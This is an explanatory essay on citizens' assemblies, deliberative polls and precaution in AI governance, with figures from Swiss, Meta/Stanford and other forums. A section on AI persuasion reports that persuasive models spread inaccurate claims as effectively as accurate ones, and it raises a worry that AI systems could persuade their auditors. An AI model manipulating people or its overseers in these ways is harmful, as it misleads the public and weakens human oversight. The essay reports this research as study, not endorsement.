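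### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how voting can turn weak individual judgement into strong collective judgement. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each of n voters independently picks the right one with probability p. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

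| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding voters makes a group more likely to be right if each voter is a little better than a coin toss, but a large group is almost certain to be wrong if each is a little worse.

The voters' errors also have to be independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that something misleads all 101 voters, such as a mistake in their briefing, and lowers each one's accuracy to 40%. The majority is then right 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 2%, or about 79%, of the time. A million voters would raise this only to 80%. Halving the chance of the shared mistake would raise it to 88% with the original 101 voters.

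Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a filter will stop a particular attack. On questions without one, such as how much risk people should accept in return for faster medical research, an assembly can show what members of the public would accept once they understood the choice.

### How an assembly works

In a citizens' assembly, members usually write joint recommendations. In a deliberative poll, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, they don't have to agree on anything, and the organisers measure how opinions change. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, describe the main steps of a deliberative poll:

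1. The organisers recruit a random, representative sample of the public and ask for their opinions.
2. Participants receive briefing materials that give the arguments on each side.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, with a facilitator or software making sure that everyone can speak.
4. They put questions to experts who disagree with one another.
5. They answer the original questions again.

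The organisers often survey a control group at the same two times. Its members don't take part in the event, so changes in their answers show the effect of other things, such as the news.

A truly random group is hard to recruit. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland, who met for four days in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies, but only 177 people (2.5% of those invited) were willing and able to attend all four days. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers used a weighted lottery to correct for such differences, but only for traits they had measured. If the volunteers were also unusually worried about AI, the lottery might not have corrected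 for that.

The Swiss participants heard from experts and two members of parliament, chose five main issues, and then drafted and voted on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit the ethical use of AI, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

The assembly also shows how a shared error could arise. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, which organised the event, gave talks on both of the first two days. One of the final proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. The proposal may be a good one. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but such ratings can miss omissions because people can't easily tell which arguments they haven't heard.

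### What people concluded about AI

In November 2025 Meta, which sells AI glasses, organised a deliberative poll about them with Stanford University. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how the opinions of 319 Americans changed:

| Proposal | Support before → after | Opposition before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always process their surroundings and decide alone when to record | 18% → 16% | 55% → 73% |
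| There should be no rules for using them in public | 36% → 24% | 48% → 65% |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 63% → 80% | 21% → 9% |
| Governments should decide how people use them in public | 32% → 39% | 49% → 46% |

In the last row, support for government control rose by about as much as the share of people with no opinion fell. The average rating barely moved, and the change could easily be due to chance. Deliberation seems to have helped undecided people form a view without persuading many opponents.

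The participants also became more positive about AI's effect on their lives (from 38% to 47%), even as they turned against using the glasses without rules. Positive views also rose in all ten national groups in Meta's forums from 2023 to 2025, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and the Swiss participants warmed to AI too. Learning more may have removed needless fears, or the events may have presented AI too favourably. A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not which of these explanations is right. An advisory committee checked Meta's briefing materials, but a sponsor can still influence the result by helping to choose the questions.

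Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a separate forum on AI agents that month, with 503 participants from the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. This safeguard can fail if users tire of the requests and approve them without checking. A future forum could tell participants about that problem and see whether the safeguard still reassures them.

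Other events have dealt with laws and national policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The poll involved 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) reports that Belgium held a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens in 2024 as part of its presidency of the European Union. The panel met over three weekends and produced nine key messages. These events have mostly been about everyday uses of AI and public policy, so they offer little guidance on how much catastrophic risk a frontier developer may take.

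### Why discussion sometimes makes people more extreme

Discussion can also push people towards extremes. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado in groups of about six. Some groups came from Boulder, a liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. They discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach agreement. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their private answers. Views within each group had also become more alike.

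Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to move further in the direction they already lean. Unlike groupthink, it doesn't require anyone to hide their doubts. Suppose six liberals know eight arguments for a climate treaty between them and only two against. A member who already knew three of the arguments for it and both against can hear five new reasons to support the treaty and none to oppose it. People may also adjust their opinions to look good to the group.

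Fishkin's polls have often had the opposite effect to the one in Colorado. Hewitt and colleagues examined four large American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, and found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank slightly, by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Several features of the polls could explain the difference. They mix people with opposing views, so participants hear arguments that their friends don't make. The briefing supplies arguments that nobody in the room would have thought of, and the facilitator stops a confident majority from dominating the discussion. Participants also don't have to reach a joint verdict, which reduces the pressure to conform.

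*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) reports a Finnish experiment in which like-minded groups discussed immigration with balanced information, facilitators and rules for discussion. The groups didn't polarise, and people who had opposed immigration became more tolerant of it. So a good procedure may prevent polarisation even among like-minded people, though one experiment on one topic can't show which part of the procedure mattered most.

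### AI as a mediator

Facilitators are expensive, and a person can't summarise thousands of opinions quickly. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule uses those rankings to choose one. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

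More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a modest margin over the 50% or so expected if the two were equally good. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the groups' opinions moved closer together, and raises the question of which voting rules would protect minorities. Suppose five people rate two drafts out of 10. Four give the first a 9 and the fifth gives it a 0, while all five give the second a 7. The first has the higher average (7.2), but the second is much closer to common ground.

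Some critics think agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests a more flexible aim, in which the AI could report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a report would be more useful to a regulator than a vague statement that everyone can sign.

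People still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the mediator works. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to avoid this by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save people time, but they might learn nothing from a discussion they didn't take part in.

Talking to a chatbot doesn't seem to replace talking to opponents either. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals from the four deliberative polls with one of six AI models. On average, their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of the people in the original polls, while a control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink. Also, 34 of the 65 proposals were about how chatbots should behave, so some participants formed their views on rules for chatbots with a chatbot's help.

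### AI as a persuader

The models in that experiment were not told to persuade anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were told to persuade with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, but the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further.

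The AI seems to have won by providing more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

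The AI was also better at raising money. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9.

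An assembly usually votes within days, so even a short-lived persuasive effect could change its recommendations. Organisers could limit the AI to short answers, have someone check its claims beforehand, and let human experts from both sides reply. Meta's forum on AI glasses offered participants a chatbot that answered only from the briefing materials, and 56.5% of them used it. This restriction keeps out claims from outside the briefing, but it spreads any mistake in the briefing to everyone who asks. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that AI systems could persuade the people auditing them. Their experiments don't test this, because the participants were members of the public with no evidence to inspect.

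### Speed, expertise and power

A citizens' assembly could decide in advance what level of AI risk is acceptable, which current capability thresholds don't settle, and leave engineers to apply the answer. It wouldn't have to handle emergencies, so it could do this despite critics' frequent objection that deliberation is too slow for AI. The Swiss assembly met in November and reported in February, by which time developers may have released new models. No assembly could have decided in time whether to stop OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in.

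Another objection is that the public lacks expertise. Condorcet's arithmetic supports this objection for technical questions on which members would do worse than chance, so an assembly shouldn't vote on whether a monitor catches enough bad behaviour. But how many jobs or lives to risk for faster progress isn't a technical question, and knowing how to train a model doesn't give anyone special authority to answer it. Experts also disagree enormously about the facts, so an assembly would need to hear from several of them and consider what to do if each turned out to be right.

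Assemblies also have little power, because governments can ignore them. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on a 150-citizen climate convention's proposals "without filter". He then rejected or weakened several of them, and in 2021 the members gave his government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. In Ireland, by contrast, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Leaving the final decision to voters, as Ireland did, also answers the complaint that assemblies shouldn't have binding power because nobody elected their members and nobody can vote them out.

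*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using government contracts to give citizens power over AI. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would spend three months learning about AI and then serve for two years. It would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Developers would have to train a model on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could recall the council early if AI changed too much. Developers could refuse by giving up the contracts, though Frazier expects few would. The plan would also have little effect on misconfigured tests or weak security, which contributed heavily to the break-ins of 2026. Experts from government and industry would write the training materials, which could again introduce a shared error.

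The political theorist Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that a global citizens' assembly, independent of developers and national governments, could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Independence would protect the assembly from their interests, but the assembly would still have to persuade them, because only a developer or a government can stop a training run.

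### Humility and the Collingridge dilemma

Since experts and assemblies can both be wrong, some scholars want technology policy to assume that they sometimes will be. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, argued in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that governments rely too heavily on methods such as formal risk assessment, which leave out what nobody knows how to measure. She wanted to supplement them by asking about four things:

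- **Framing:** has someone defined the problem too narrowly?
- **Vulnerability:** who is most likely to suffer harm, and why?
- **Distribution:** who gets the benefits and who bears the risks?
- **Learning:** how will people draw lessons from events that have several explanations?

The question about distribution applies to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI stood to benefit from its hacking tests, but part of the risk fell on another company that had never agreed to them. A regulator can use Jasanoff's questions to find such problems, but not to decide how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains.

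Timing is a further difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. A government could easily have restricted coding agents when hardly anyone used them, but it would have had little idea what to restrict.

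Because early forecasts are so unreliable, Collingridge recommended decisions that people can recognise as mistakes and reverse at low cost. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case releasing it to everyone is worth 10 points. If it has a serious flaw, releasing it costs 50. The expected value of a full release is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

so the developer should keep the model back. But it could first release the model to a small group. Suppose the delay reduces the benefit to 8 points, and withdrawing a flawed model at this stage limits the harm to 5. The expected value is then

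0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 5.4

If the early stage reveals the flaw only half the time, the value drops to 0.9. If it never does, the value is −3.6, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once.

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and the full one in November, after watching for misuse and finding no strong evidence of it. This approach works only if early users run into the same problems as later users, and if the developer can still withdraw the model. A developer can't recall copies of a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that define it).

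Review dates and expiry clauses can make legislators' decisions easier to reverse. A review date requires someone to reconsider a law, while an expiry clause ends it unless the legislature renews it. But renewal can become routine. When 16 surveillance powers in the American Patriot Act of 2001 were about to expire, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

An expiry clause also means that whoever wants renewal must make the case for it. Supporters of a restriction on AI must win the argument again when it expires, perhaps after several quiet years in which the danger seems remote, while a developer whose licence expires must show that it still deserves one.

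Easy reversal can be a drawback. A rule fixed in advance helps a developer resist temptation because it is hard to abandon. Developers can make safeguards hard to remove while still keeping releases easy to undo.

### The precautionary principle and its costs

The precautionary principle is a guide to how governments should act before they have proof of harm. The Rio Declaration, which more than 170 countries adopted in 1992, states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This moderate version takes costs into account and doesn't require a ban. Under stronger versions, anyone who wants to introduce a technology must show that it is safe.

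In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle can't guide decisions because every option carries risks. A government that bans an AI system for diagnosing cancer avoids the system's errors but accepts the deaths the system would have prevented. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both using the system and banning it.

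These harms can be large. Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and electricity prices rose as fossil fuels replaced nuclear power. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimate that people used less heating as a result, and that the additional deaths from cold outnumbered the deaths caused by the accident.

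Supporters of precaution can reply that a regulator can end a delay but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to accept a larger expected loss from waiting when the alternative might be human extinction. It is a much weaker reason to delay a product whose worst likely failure is expensive but repairable. Delays also cause some permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a treatment, so a regulator that orders a pause should estimate these losses as carefully as the risk it wants to avoid.
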